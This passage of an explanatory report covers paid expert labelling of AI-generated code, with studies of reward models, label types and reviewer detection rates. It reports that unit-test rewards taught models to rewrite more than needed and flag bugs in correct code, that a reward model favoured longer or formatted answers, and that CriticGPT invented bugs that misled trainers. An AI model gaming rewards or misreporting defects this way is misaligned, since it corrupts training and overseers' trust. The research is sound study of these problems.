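# Expert labelling of AI-generated code: cost, scale and the limits of human review

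## What do experts label, and what is the labelling meant to fix?

Expert labelling of AI-generated code means paying professional programmers to judge code that a language model has written, so that an AI developer can train a model on their judgements. A programmer might accept or reject a piece of code, rank it against another, comment on particular lines or rewrite it. Each recorded judgement is a label. Companies such as OpenAI and NVIDIA have collected such labels, mostly from contractors. They pay for labels because some of the code that models learn from is faulty, and professional programmers should be able to tell which parts.

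### The training steps

The longest stage of a code model's training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a fragment of text) across a very large body of existing code and prose. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes a coding model whose continued pre-training covered 370 programming languages and included about 600 billion tokens of code from whole repositories.

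A pre-trained model can continue a program but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then fine-tune it on example requests, training it to imitate a good solution to each. People can write these solutions. For *Unlock the Correlation between Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Chen, Han and colleagues invited a few experts to answer 100 Python programming questions. Developers now also use strong models to write the examples and automatic checks to filter them, as the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes.

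Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model much better or much worse. In *DataRecipe*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with a small model that solved 33.5% of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, on the first attempt. Fine-tuning on 897 data-science problems raised its score to 41.5%, while fine-tuning on 2,380 snippets from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow lowered it to 18.3%.

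In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and the developer rewards the good ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a limited number of outputs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjusts the code model until its outputs score well with the reward model. A few thousand human labels can therefore steer training on any number of new outputs, and any consistent mistake in the labels also affects that training.

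Reinforcement learning from automatic checks does not use a reward model. The usual check is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the reward was 1 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise. People don't have to look at the output or write the tests. The Qwen Team had models propose tests and kept the ones on which independently generated solutions agreed most.

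### Where bad code gets in

Developers collect training code from public projects, and it includes those projects' faults. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran Semgrep, a tool that checks code for patterns of known faults without running it, on 4.4 million Python functions from a public training set. It flagged 4.98% of them, and nearly another 1% were not valid Python. They then fine-tuned one model on the full set and another on the set with those functions removed, and asked both to write the same 551,000 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first model's output and 2.16% of the second's, while the two models did about equally well on correctness.

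This experiment is good evidence that bad training code causes bad output, and such evidence is scarce. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on the link and notes that few studies change one property of the data while holding the rest constant. But the same tool cleaned the experiment's data and graded its results, so the experiment covers only faults for which someone had already written a pattern, most of them security faults. It involved no expert reviewers.

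Other bugs show up only in a file's later history. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) traced the files of The Stack v2, a large public pre-training set, through later versions in public repositories. About 17% of the files had a newer version, and 17% of those updates were bug fixes, so roughly 3% of the files in the set contain bugs that have already been fixed elsewhere. The true share is presumably higher, since the method misses any bug that nobody fixed. Even the cleaned edition contained code open to 6,947 publicly catalogued security flaws. The full set contains some 583 million distinct files. At a minute each, one person would need nearly five thousand working years to read them, and Jahanshahi and Mockus conclude that curation at this scale has to be automatic. Expert labels are therefore used in the later steps.

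The faulty code in fine-tuning data increasingly comes from models. If a model writes the fine-tuning examples, the next model is trained on its mistakes. Together AI, a company that hosts and trains open models, generated 258,000 recorded attempts at 51,000 programming tasks and kept the 155,000 that tests had verified. Tests remove the attempts that plainly fail. They remove much less of the wordy code, full of needless error-catching blocks, that Cognition, the developer of the coding agent Devin, calls "AI slop", because such code may work perfectly well.

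The tests themselves are the other source of error. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug-fixing tasks in which hidden tests determine the reward. Of 1,854 distinct fixes that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong. The audit counted a fix as wrong only if two AI models judged it so and running a script showed that it broke something. (Two of the researchers checked 15 of these without seeing the verdicts; one agreed with the verdict on 10 and the other on 12.) The reverse error was also common. Of the tasks judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes, for instance because it calls an internal function that isn't in the task description.

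It is less clear how much this harms the model. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a sudden drop in accuracy midway through training after its developers mixed in problems with weak tests. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes, but detected no change in the trained model's scores. Three quarters of the wrong fixes still got through, so this result does not show that wrong fixes are harmless.

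### Six kinds of label, and one small bug

An example from OpenAI shows what an expert could add. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a study of models that comment on code, illustrate their method with a request for a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. ChatGPT's original answer was correct and built a new empty list on each pass of a loop. A contractor then planted a bug, that is, put in a defect on purpose so that the researchers would know whether a reviewer found it:

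```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

When this Python function is called to make three empty lists, it creates one list and returns three references to it. Adding the number 7 to the first list therefore adds it to the second and third as well. A unit test that checks only the number of lists returned still passes.

| Kind of label | What a reviewer would record here | Main use in training |
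|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Reject | Choosing examples for fine-tuning |
| Preference comparison | The loop version is much better than this one | Training the reward model in RLHF |
| Line-by-line mark | The fault is in the second line, at the multiplication | Reinforcement learning that targets the faulty part |
| Written critique | All *n* entries are the same list, so a change to one changes them all | Training an AI critic, a model that writes comments on defects in code |
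| Corrected program | `return [list() for _ in range(n)]` | An example to imitate in fine-tuning |
| Test or rubric | Add an item to the first list and check that the second is still empty | Reinforcement learning from automatic checks |

A bare verdict such as "reject" is quick to give but carries the least information. The developer can't tell from it whether the problem was the shared list or the function's name.

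Comparisons carry a little more information. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published 8,857 comparisons of coding answers, made by people with work experience in software engineering. Three to five reviewers rated each pair on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The format's weakness is that one answer can win even when both programs are broken. Reviewers could declare neither answer valid, and the researchers discarded those pairs, but that only helps if the reviewer notices the problem. An inattentive reviewer shown two versions of the shared-list bug would clearly prefer the one with the nicer function name. Some preferences are also a matter of taste, as in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), where 73 annotators compared Python solutions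 that differed in ways such as how heavily they were commented.

Experts use marks to show where code is faulty and critiques to explain why. OpenAI's contractors attached each comment to a quoted piece of the program, and in one example the contractor who planted the bug also wrote the comment explaining it. Another comment in that example says the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive, which is arguably true but irrelevant to the bug. Contractors therefore rated whole critiques from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether the critique named the planted bug, missed anything serious, or contained nitpicks or invented problems. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train their critic. Marks on the faulty segment can also be used to train the code model itself, as in *Text2Grad* (2025), although GPT-4o, not a human, supplied the marks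 there.

Correcting code is the most demanding task for a reviewer. For a companion dataset described in *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered written feedback on 18,404 coding answers. A separate group of people used the feedback to edit answers, which left 3,548 usable coding answers with their edited versions. The edited versions were 782 characters longer on average, probably because the editors added comments and code to handle unusual inputs. The researchers excluded answers that most reviewers had rated useless, since those needed rewriting from scratch, so the corrections cover code that was already partly right. They used the data to train one model to give feedback and another to apply it.

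Once an expert has written a test or rubric (a list of criteria for scoring an output), it can label every later attempt at the task, which makes good use of the expert's expensive time. Cognition worked with senior engineers and open-source maintainers to design training tasks graded by tests, rubrics for code quality, and an AI agent that tries out the result in a browser. In its job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer*, the data-labelling company Surge AI seeks people to design tasks, review model output, and write tests and rubrics. Experts can also decide how much each criterion counts. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a rubric for evaluating coding agents rather than training them, uses expert judgements to weight accuracy at 50%, code quality at 35% and user experience at 15%.

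Most of these labels can also be produced automatically. In the Qwen Team's pipeline, an AI agent plays the user and runs the proposed code to decide what to keep, and a judging model compares answers in pairs. So a developer usually has to decide whether an expert's label is enough better than a cheap automatic one to justify the extra cost.

### Ways for a label to be wrong

A reviewer who passes the shared-list function makes a false accept, giving defective code a good label. A reviewer who rejects the correct loop version makes a false reject. When the label serves as a reward, false accepts reinforce wrong behaviour and false rejects penalise right behaviour, according to the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Researchers who study tests as rewards call a false accept a "false positive" because the code passed, but people who study bug-finding tools use that phrase for a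 false alarm, which is closer to a false reject.

The detection rate is the share of defects that a reviewer finds, and purity is the share of accepted code that is sound. In a hypothetical batch of 100 programs, 30 contain one defect each. A reviewer finds 18 of the 30 defects, a detection rate of 60%, and mistakenly rejects 7 of the 70 sound programs. Of the 75 programs accepted, 63 are sound, so review has raised purity from 70% to 84%. Neither figure is enough alone, because a reviewer who rejected every program would have a perfect detection rate but leave no training data, and the reviewer in the example would leave less pure code if the original batch were worse.

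### Labelling and ordinary code review

Programmers were checking each other's code for defects long before anyone trained a model on the results. In ordinary code review, a colleague examines a proposed change, often called a pull request, to fix problems before it goes into the shared codebase. When code is labelled for training, the model's developer may discard the program and keep only the judgement, and any benefit appears in code the model writes later. A bug missed in code review stays in one product until somebody finds it, while a bug missed in labelling becomes an example of acceptable code in the training set. The model may then imitate it many times, or it may have little effect among thousands of better examples.

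Evidence about code review is relevant to labelling because the hard part of both jobs is finding mistakes in code that someone else produced. People who run labelling projects also make this connection. OpenAI required its contractors to describe each planted bug as though they had caught it in code review, and Wang and colleagues compare their feedback-and-edit process to handling a pull request.

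A detection rate from ordinary code review is a rough guide to what a paid labeller will find, and it could be too high or too low. A colleague knows the codebase and can ask the author what a line is for, whereas a contractor typically gets a request and an answer with no history. But the programs in OpenAI's study were short and each fit in one file, and the contractors could run the code, look things up and decline a task.

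## Does training on expert labels produce a better code model?

Training on expert labels produced a better code model in most published experiments, but there are few such experiments, and the gains range from almost nothing to about ten percentage points. Arguments for expert labelling often conflate three claims: that labels improve the training data, that the better data produces a better model, and that labels are the best use of a training budget. Since 2023, researchers have tested the second claim several times and, in doing so, partly tested the first. Nobody appears to have published a test of the third claim for code, which would compare a model trained on expert labels with one given test-based training at the same cost.

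### Explaining errors to a model in 2023

The clearest experiment is also an old one. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, worked with CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python exercises with three unit tests each. Their method runs as follows:

1. The model writes 30 programs for each exercise and the researchers run the tests. On 321 exercises, all 30 programs failed.
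2. A contractor hired through Surge AI picks a failing program that looks easy to fix, and writes down what is wrong with it and how to fix it.
3. A second copy of the model learns to carry out such repairs. It trains on 44 examples that also include the contractor's own repaired program.
4. This repair model receives 128 other failing programs, each with a contractor's explanation, and writes 30 repairs for each. The tests pick out the repairs that work. For 78 of the exercises there was at least one.
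5. The original model trains on those 78 programs as examples of how to answer the exercises.

One exercise was to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers. The contractor explained that the program had to ignore negative numbers and zero, and the fix took one extra line.

The researchers then tested the model on 100 other exercises and compared it with copies trained on other solutions to the same tasks. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, replaced the contractors in two of the comparisons.

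| Further training | Passes on the first attempt | At least one pass in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Repair model's programs, from human explanations | 36% | 68% |
| Human-written repairs | 33% | 68% |
| MBPP's own reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's explanations and repairs, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's explanations and repairs, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

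A ten-point gain from 78 examples is large. The content of the explanations mattered, too. Before any training, CodeGen repaired 13.8% of the faulty programs within ten attempts when given the right explanations, and 4.0% when the researchers shuffled them so that each described another program's bug. Whether explaining an error works better than correcting it is much less clear. The lead over human-written repairs is three points on 100 exercises, and it disappears when the model gets ten attempts.

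Training on the reference solutions lowered the first-attempt pass rate, even though the solutions are correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that more of them were written in ways unfamiliar to CodeGen, whereas a repair changes only the faulty part of the model's own program. If so, a correction is useful partly because it is close to what the model would have written anyway, and a developer may not need an expert to get that closeness.

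In 2023, machine feedback on code was a poor substitute for an expert's. In a sample of 50 comments by InstructGPT on programs that had failed their tests, 14% identified nothing to fix and 8% were irrelevant. The researchers expected the gap between human and machine feedback to narrow. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), a benchmark, used GPT-4o to write what it called expert-level feedback at about 1.5% of the cost of human annotation. However, GPT-4o had the correct program to compare against, which a developer often lacks.

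Chen and colleagues also didn't train a copy of CodeGen on its own passing programs, a comparison that would matter a great deal now. CodeGen had solved two thirds of the exercises at least once in its 30 attempts, and those solutions were free training examples. Without that comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the ten-point gain tests alone would have produced. Contractors explained 172 programs, including 50 that the repair model then failed to fix. At an average of $23 for each explanation and repair, that comes to about $4,000.

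### Combining marks on single lines

Those contractors spent an average of 27 minutes on each program. Marking lines as right or wrong is less work, so several people can mark the same program and a formula can combine their marks. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, trained 17 open models of up to 15 billion parameters this way. Ten students, ranging from beginners to experts, did the marking as coursework. They looked for faulty lines in each model's answers to 15 problems from the programming-practice site LeetCode.

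The method first uses questions with known answers to estimate *p*, each student's probability of marking a line correctly. Each new line starts with even odds of being correct. A student's mark of "right" multiplies those odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a mark of "wrong" divides them by the same number.

Suppose a student who is 80% reliable marks a line wrong, and two students who are 60% reliable mark it right. The odds that the line is right are 1/4 × 3/2 × 3/2, or 9 to 16, which is a probability of 36%. The line counts as faulty even though most of the students approved it. This calculation assumes that the students make mistakes independently. If the bug is hard to see and all three miss it, the formula gives a 90% probability that the line is sound.

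The reward for a program is the share of its lines that count as correct, which is a questionable choice. The shared-list function described earlier has one faulty line out of two, so it would earn 0.5, and a 20-line program with one fatal mistake would earn 0.95. A good unit test would give both 0.

The average first-attempt pass rate on HumanEval rose by about 0.2 percentage points, or about a third of one exercise out of 164. Eight models improved, three got worse and six did not change. More than half of the total gain came from one model, InCoder-6B, which rose from 7.0% to 8.6%. The average gain on MBPP was about the same.

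Wong and Tan call the improvement significant and suggest that more feedback would have improved the model further. They may be right, but they did not train any model on random marks or on test results for comparison, so it isn't possible to tell whether the students' judgement contributed anything. Most of the annotators were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence for or against expert labelling.

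### The form of the label

An Apple study from the same year is more informative, although its experts were designers, not programmers. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 professional designers to judge web pages coded by Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model. The designers saw the finished pages, not the code. They spent ten and a half minutes on each of four kinds of feedback: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, drawing boxes on a page and attaching a comment to each, and editing the page in design software. Where a designer had commented, a language model changed the code to follow the comment, and the researchers treated the changed page as better than the original.

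The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. Each scored about 400,000 generated pages. The researchers then trained the code model to favour the top-scoring page for each request over a randomly chosen one.

| Feedback | Labels collected in equal time | How often researchers, judging blind, preferred the same page | Effect on the code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better page | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worse than before training |
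| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% | Little or none |
| Boxes with comments | 181 | 63.6% | Largest improvement |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Improvement |

The 181 boxed comments took designers less than four hours in total. The rankings were nearly six times as numerous and did harm when used for training. Other experts agreed with the designers' rankings only 49.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The researchers had already filtered out the worst pages, so the designers were choosing between pages with different faults, and a ranking does not show what those faults are.

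The size of the gain is uncertain. Six members of the research team judged the final models, with about 27 comparisons for each pair. A ready-made reward model trained without designers' labels also improved Qwen2.5-Coder, so some of the benefit came from the training procedure. However, the reward model built from the boxed comments also improved two other models, and the judges preferred the better one, Qwen3-Coder, to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.

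Human labels are also well suited to design, because no unit test can check whether a page looks good. The same few hours of expert time would probably add less where tests can check most of what matters.

### Preferences on a larger model

Wang and colleagues tried their expert comparisons on a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They combined the 8,857 coding comparisons with about 23,600 comparisons on general and scientific questions, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it to train Llama by reinforcement learning. Llama's score rose from 51.7 to 62.0 on the coding part of WildBench, a benchmark in which a model grades answers to real users' requests.

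Only some of that rise can be due to the coding labels. An older NVIDIA reward model, trained on a dataset that excluded coding requests, raised Llama's score to 57.6 under the same procedure. So human labels on non-coding requests were enough to produce 5.9 of the 10.3 points. The other 4.4 points could come from the coding labels, the larger number of general labels or differences between the two reward models.

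Wang and colleagues trained reward models with and without the coding labels, but did not run the reinforcement learning without them. They measured how often each reward model ranked a correct program above an incorrect one. Leaving out the coding labels did not lower accuracy on either benchmark. On the code section of RM-Bench, accuracy was 68.4% without them and 66.1% with them. On the coding section of JudgeBench, which has only 42 pairs, it was 71.4% either way. A reward model trained on the coding labels alone scored 65.5% on RM-Bench and 54.8% on JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50% on each.

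They attribute this to the benchmarks counting only correctness, while their instructions also asked reviewers to consider comments and coding style. Consistent with this, the reward model trained only on coding labels chose the right answer 94.0% of the time across all subjects in RM-Bench when that answer was the longer or more heavily formatted one, but 52.2% of the time when the wrong answer was. Reviewers who care about presentation may be useful to people who have to read the code, but here a reward model learned rather little from their labels about whether the code works.

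This is the closest that published work on a large model comes to isolating the effect of expert code labels. OpenAI's study of AI critics does not answer the question either, because McAleese and colleagues did not compare final models trained with and without the critic's help, which they judged too expensive.

### Corrections from programmers at work

Many professional programmers already correct machine-written code every day, and some AI developers train models on those corrections. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes how Tencent did this with a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The system stores the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever code is then between the two as the right answer. A language model trims that answer to the length of a single suggestion, and automatic checks drop samples that contain invalid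 syntax or passwords.

The team trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 of these samples. Programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7% for an earlier version trained on a fixed set of human-made examples. Among users outside the company, the rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had not just learned the habits of Tencent's staff.

This is a large gain in real use, but accepted code may still be incorrect. The internal figure also rose over five months while the team kept changing its filters and the mix of data. About one sample in eleven in that mix taught the model when to suggest nothing, and a tool that withholds doubtful suggestions will have a higher acceptance rate even if its code is no better. The tool's share of all code rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Dong and colleagues also note that the code a programmer leaves behind may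 be a quick workaround.

Such data is attractive because it is plentiful. More than 10,000 programmers use the tool each day and trigger an average of 273 requests each, so 50,000 samples are a small fraction of one day's traffic. Project histories are another source. The reward models in *Themis* (2026) learn from more than 350,000 code preferences, about 40 times the number of coding comparisons that NVIDIA bought. These preferences come from synthetic data and from commits, which are the saved changes in a project's history. Corrections of AI agents, which work through a task over many steps, are only starting to be available. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real sessions in which users push back against the agent in nearly half of turns, and proposes using them for benchmarks and simulated users.

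### From small models to current ones

Developers of current coding models publish very little about how much human labels improved their models. MiniMax, which releases open models, is unusual in having discussed the subject. In a conference talk, *Minimax M2* (2025), MiniMax researcher Song said the company used in-house "expert developers" as reward models. These developers helped define tasks such as bug fixing, identified the behaviour that programmers trust, and scored the model's work. Song did not quantify the effect on the model's performance.

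MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes coding rewards based on tests. For a bug fix, the tests that used to fail must now pass, and those that used to pass must still pass. MiniMax's article on a later model, *M2.1*, recommends the test pass rate as a reward because it avoids "the noise introduced by human labeling". These accounts are compatible, since tests can show whether a fix works while staff judge whether they would want to use the result. But the accounts give no reason to think that the staff's scores made a measurable difference.

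Without such figures, the small experiments have to serve as a guide to the large ones, but their results apply only in part. CodeGen was failing exercises meant for beginners, and the contractors could choose a program that looked easy to fix. MiniMax-M2.7, by contrast, scores 56.2% on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of changes to real codebases. To explain one of its failures, a reviewer may have to understand several files, and the explanation will take longer and contain mistakes more often, so another ten-point gain from 78 examples is unlikely.

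Two findings are more likely to hold for models stronger than CodeGen, because they concern how fine-tuning works. One is that a model learns more from corrections close to its own output than from unfamiliar solutions, and the other is that a label should identify the fault. Wong and Tan suggest that larger models benefit more from their method, but the first-attempt gain on HumanEval was also about 0.2 points for their three largest models.

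### The same money spent another way

The nearest thing to a comparison at equal cost comes from outside programming. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent fixed budgets on either human comparisons, at an estimated $1.30 each, or conversations that one model wrote and another judged, at one or two cents each. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, for general helpfulness and for summarising.

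At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the AI-made data did at least as well as the human data. Human comparisons produced the more helpful model in two cases out of three, but only with a budget of $13,000, and they never caught up on summarising. Splitting the budget between the two kinds of data did not help. At $13,000, summaries from Llama 3.1, one of the models, beat the reference summaries in at most 56% of cases after mixed training, compared with 59% after training on human data alone and 72% after training on AI-made data alone.

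The set-up may explain some of this. A model graded the results, although it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. The AI-made sets also contained different conversations and answers, so Banerjee and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the labeller. The human data also varied widely. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse, while training on comparisons by annotators with written guidelines kept improving them as the budget grew.

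Price is the larger problem for expert labels on code. $1,000 buys 769 comparisons at $1.30 each, but only 43 explanations with repairs at the $23 each that Chen and colleagues paid. Each explanation with a repair would have to improve the model as much as about 18 comparisons just to match human data that already performed worse than AI-generated data. That is possible, given how much CodeGen gained from 78 repairs and how little the designers' rankings helped, but nobody has shown it.

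Code labels also compete with automatic rewards, which keep improving. In reinforcement learning, the reward model in *CodeScaler* (2026) produced better results than rewards from running the code, and it raised the trained model's score by 14.64 points over its starting point without any test cases. So a reward model can beat tests, but this result doesn't show whether expert labels are the best way to build one.

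Some faults caused by training on unit tests can be corrected automatically. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found that training on unit tests alone raised pass rates when models debugged code, but also taught them to change more than necessary and to wrongly identify bugs in correct programs. Adding a reward for small, verified edits cut the average change from between 7 and 15 lines to 3, at about the same pass rate. A comparison between expert labels and test-based training would therefore need to include rewards like this one in the test-based training, and to measure more than pass rates, since a model can pass every test while changing more code than necessary.

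## How many defects do expert reviewers find, and why do they miss the rest?

In experiments where researchers knew which defects a program contained, experienced programmers usually missed at least a third of them and often half or more. Nearly everyone missed some security flaws. Contractors who label code for AI developers probably do no better. In 2024 OpenAI found that its contractors caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did, even though the contractors spent most of an hour on each short program.

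Researchers can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many defects reviewers missed. Ordinary review records don't include that number, so the most useful evidence comes from studies with planted bugs.

### OpenAI's contractors

The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues tested came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They reviewed answers written by ChatGPT and then altered by other contractors. In the study's training data, the altered answers averaged about 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines.

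The procedure favoured bugs that were hard to find. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into an answer, then tested whether an AI critic could find it. If the critic found the bug in all three attempts, the contractor was supposed to plant a trickier one, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

A second contractor then reviewed the altered program and wrote a critique. So did ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Contractors then compared several critiques of the same program without knowing who had written them. They were given the description of the planted bug and recorded whether each critique mentioned it.

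The contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to review each program. They declined only 4% of the tasks, mostly because the request was broken or not in English. Both models still caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues show the contractors' detection rate only in a bar chart, without an exact figure. On these programs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

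The test favoured bugs that an AI critic had already missed, which was unfair to the models. It also helped CriticGPT, which had trained on bugs planted in the same way, but ordinary ChatGPT did much better than the contractors without that training.

Planted bugs may not resemble the mistakes that models make, so the researchers ran a second test on errors that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had caught during normal labelling. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, a smaller lead than on the planted bugs. But these errors were easier to spot, since a contractor had already found each one. Neither test covers the ChatGPT errors that contractors missed, which enter the training data with a good label.

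McAleese and colleagues read through the human critiques to find out why the contractors did so poorly. They give three reasons, starting with the most important:

1. The contractors wrote short reviews. They made fewer comments than the models did, and throughout the project a critique that made more claims was more likely to include the planted bug.
2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library.
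3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to find.

This ranking is the researchers' judgement, which they did not test by experiment. To collect separate evidence on difficulty, they showed contractors two solutions to a competitive programming problem and gave them twenty minutes to pick the one that passed the tests, without running any code. The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and showing them an AI critique made no significant difference.

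The contractors were typical of the people OpenAI employed, not the best it could have found. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely have outperformed the models of the time. Those models are now more than two years old, and the gap between models and human reviewers has probably widened since.

### Reviews written with an AI critic

Some contractors started from a review containing CriticGPT's comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added one of their own. These assisted reviews were much less likely to omit a serious problem than reviews by people working alone. On ChatGPT's own errors, raters judged the assisted review better overall than the unassisted one 60.4% of the time. This figure does not measure the share of bugs found.

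Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote reviews that were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly helped by removing false or trivial complaints. In one example, a user wanted a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`, so it would also open files in `/safedir_old`. CriticGPT pointed out this flaw, but it also objected that the function could not write to files, although the user had not asked for that.

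CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. It did this much more often than people working alone, with assisted reviewers in between. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug. The researchers could make CriticGPT write longer critiques, which caught more bugs but contained more false claims. They did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

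Another experiment, also from 2024, found no benefit from AI assistance. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 programmers, who had 11 years' experience on average. The problems ranged from logic bugs to duplicated code and misleading documentation. Reviewers working alone found a median of 50% of them. Other reviewers started from a ChatGPT review, which had found 42% on average, and they also reached a median of 50%.

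If the reviewers and ChatGPT had found problems independently, together they would have found about 71%, since the reviewers would have caught half of the 58% that ChatGPT missed. The potential gain was smaller than this suggests because some problems are easy for both to find, but the assisted reviewers achieved almost none of it. They mostly commented on places that ChatGPT had already flagged. Across the 24 reviews in each group, assisted reviewers commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for unassisted reviewers.

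In both experiments, people mostly worked from the AI's list and added little. The contractors did better with CriticGPT because its list was much better than an unassisted contractor's. Reviewers in the Tufano experiment did not improve, since ChatGPT's list was about as good as what they would have found alone. An AI review is therefore most useful when the AI is a better reviewer than the human. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human has finished reviewing.

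Their experiment also gives some reason to doubt that reviewers miss bugs because their reviews are short. Assisted reviewers reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for people working alone, but the extra problems were mostly minor. Asking contractors to write more comments might likewise turn up mostly minor problems.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

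The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they do not show that reviewers with a critic find four times as many errors. The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged one answer in four, for example, the errors found this way would amount to 6% of all the "flawless" answers, the same share that the second contractors found without help. The result does show that CriticGPT's flags were a good guide to which answers to recheck, and that an answer with a top rating from one contractor could still contain errors.

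The study used only short answers, and each planted bug was confined to one place in the code. In a larger program, a bug can arise from two distant pieces of code that each look correct. OpenAI acknowledges that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge an extremely complex answer. It also expects labelling to get harder as models improve, because their remaining mistakes will be subtler.

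### Detection rates in ordinary code review

One often-quoted figure for code review is much higher than any in these experiments. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a formal process in which a team with assigned roles inspects a program together. According to *Inspect Code* (Yoakum, 2019), inspection can account for as much as 82% of all errors found in software.

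This is a share of the errors found, so it overstates the detection rate if any errors went undiscovered. Suppose inspection finds 82 errors, testing finds another 18, and 50 remain undiscovered. Inspection then accounts for 82% of the errors found, but its detection rate is 82 out of 150, or 55%. Fagan's process was also far more thorough than labelling. According to Yoakum, it used about 15% of a project's development resources. It also involved a meeting, whereas a labelling contractor usually works alone.

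More recent experiments have planted defects in code and tested reviewers individually. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 volunteers to review about 140 lines of Java from a system for managing employees' holidays. Of the volunteers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The code contained one of two security flaws and an ordinary bug, which 52% of the volunteers found.

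The first flaw was SQL injection. The program inserted text from the user directly into a database command, so an attacker could type in their own commands. Of the 80 people who received this version, 65% found the flaw. In the other version, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could enter a negative number and gain an unfair benefit. Of the 66 people who received this version, only 14 (21%) found the flaw.

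Both flaws arise because the program trusts whatever the user enters, and a programmer would fix them in similar ways. But SQL injection is a textbook example, and many of those who found it said it was common and easy to notice. Finding the other flaw meant imagining what a user might do with a negative number. An expert who only recognises familiar patterns is less useful to an AI developer, because tools such as Semgrep can search for many of those patterns automatically.

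After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection now found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number.

In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, the same trade-off that OpenAI later found in CriticGPT.

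The lowest detection rate comes from *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 150 other participants. The code, 160 lines of Java for registering website users, had two flaws. It wrote sensitive user data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Of the 33 people who reviewed the code without special instructions, one found the logging flaw and seven found the MD5 flaw.

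| Experiment | Planted defect | Reviews | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues (2021) | SQL injection | 80 | 65% |
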